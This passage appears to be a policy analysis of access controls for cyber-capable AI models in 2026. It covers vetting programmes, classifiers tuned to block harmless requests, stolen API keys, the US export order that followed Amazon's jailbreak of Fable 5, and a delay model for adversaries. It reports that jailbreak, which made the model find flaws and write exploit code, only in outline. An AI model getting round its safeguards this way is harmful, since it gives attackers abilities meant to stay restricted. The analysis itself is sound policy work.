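Because harmful and honest requests look alike, developers have started to check customers as well as requests. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, who use it to find and repair flaws in important software under Project Glasswing. A week later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer limits on security work, to vetted companies and researchers. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reports that OpenAI also expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to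 thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Only the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which is monitored by classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to harmful cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. Someone who gets a request past them should therefore usually reach only a harmless skill that was blocked as a precaution. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets defenders do work that the safeguards would otherwise block.

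Vetting spares honest specialists some of these mistaken refusals. But, like the account checks against distillation, it disadvantages people with few documents to show, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

Vetting also makes the approved users attractive targets. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole API keys from an AI company that held customers' access to several models, then attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, the group wanted an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, all of which failed. If a programme has 3,000 members and each has a one in a thousand chance of losing control of their account each year, attackers will take over about three accounts a year. The developer can still notice the misuse and close those accounts, which it could not do with stolen weights.

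Anthropic's September report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in the cases it covered, apart from one distillation campaign. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for only about two of the report's nine months. Attackers may also have kept using older models because those already met their needs.

Uren thinks limits on access are bound to fail because open-weight models keep improving. The argument is convincing for routine hacking, which no longer requires a frontier model, but less so for the most advanced skills, such as developing browser exploits, where Kimi K3 fell far behind the leading American models. Restricting access to vetted users can keep such skills from ordinary customers until an open-weight model catches up, as long as nobody steals the weights first.

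### The export controls of June 2026

The American government briefly went much further. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos or Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied even to foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

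The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

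The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. The government said the technique gave users of Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all the models it had tested could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from adversaries. But the company was defending its own product, and the government did not give its evidence in the letter.

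The legal basis was also new. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

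On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) quotes from his letter. Foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners could also use the model. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models after reassessing the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

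Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers".

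A rule based on nationality would mostly stop foreigners who give their real names. The Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates could have used an American victim's keys. The order also cut off defenders abroad, who needed the models to repair their own systems, and did nothing to stop anyone from stealing weights or publishing an equivalent model.

### The shortest route

A simple calculation shows how the defences depend on one another. An adversary who can choose among several routes will obtain the model by the fastest:

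*delay = the shortest of the delays on the routes the actor can use*

Suppose a capable state can steal a model in 1 month, download an equivalent after 4, or replicate it in 12. Its delay is 1 month. If the developer makes theft impossible, the state waits for the public release, which adds 3 months. Preventing only replication or only the release adds nothing, because the state can still steal the model in 1 month. Preventing both theft and release adds 11 months, because the state then has to replicate the model.

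The table repeats the calculation for other actors. All the delays are illustrative and in months. The replication figures for the smaller state and the criminal group assume budgets of $100 million and $1 million respectively, and both use the central estimate of how fast training gets cheaper. The extremist group waits longer for a release because it needs a model small enough to run on a home computer.

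| Actor | Theft | Release | Replication | Delay now | Theft prevented | Release prevented | Both prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cyber power | 1 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Smaller state | 9 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 22 |
| Criminal group | Not possible | 4 | 76 | 4 | 4 | 76 | 76 |
| Small extremist group | Not possible | 12 | Not possible | 12 | 12 | No route | No route |

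On these figures, better security for the weights delays only the leading power. If publishers held back their models for two more months, that would instead delay the smaller state, the criminals and the extremists by two months each. If the extra delay exceeded five months, the smaller state would do better to steal the model.

Few defences make a theft impossible. If a theft succeeds with probability *q*, and the state otherwise waits for the release, then:

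*average delay = q × 1 month + (1 − q) × 4 months*

Security that cuts the state's chance of stealing the model from 80 to 40 per cent raises its average delay from 1.6 to 2.8 months. That adds 1.2 months, whereas preventing theft altogether would add 2.4.

Access through an ordinary account affects the delay more than any of these factors. If the developer sells a skill to everybody, the delay is zero for all four actors, and neither secure weights nor a later release changes that. The table therefore applies only to skills that classifiers or vetting keep out of ordinary accounts. If an actor can jailbreak the model or take over a vetted account, its delay is the time that takes.

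The calculation also does not include progress at the frontier. A thief gets the frontier model, but by the time an equivalent is published, the developer already has something better. A state that stole every new model would stay one month behind, compared with four months for a state that always waited. As Nevo pointed out, such a gap matters to a state competing for a lead, but much less to a group that needs one particular capability.

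The routes also affect each other. Some publishers of open-weight models allegedly depend on distillation, so better defences against it may lengthen everyone's wait for a public release. A theft could shorten that wait. If a state stole a model after one month and somebody leaked the copy, the criminal group could download it three months earlier than otherwise, even though it could never have stolen the weights itself.
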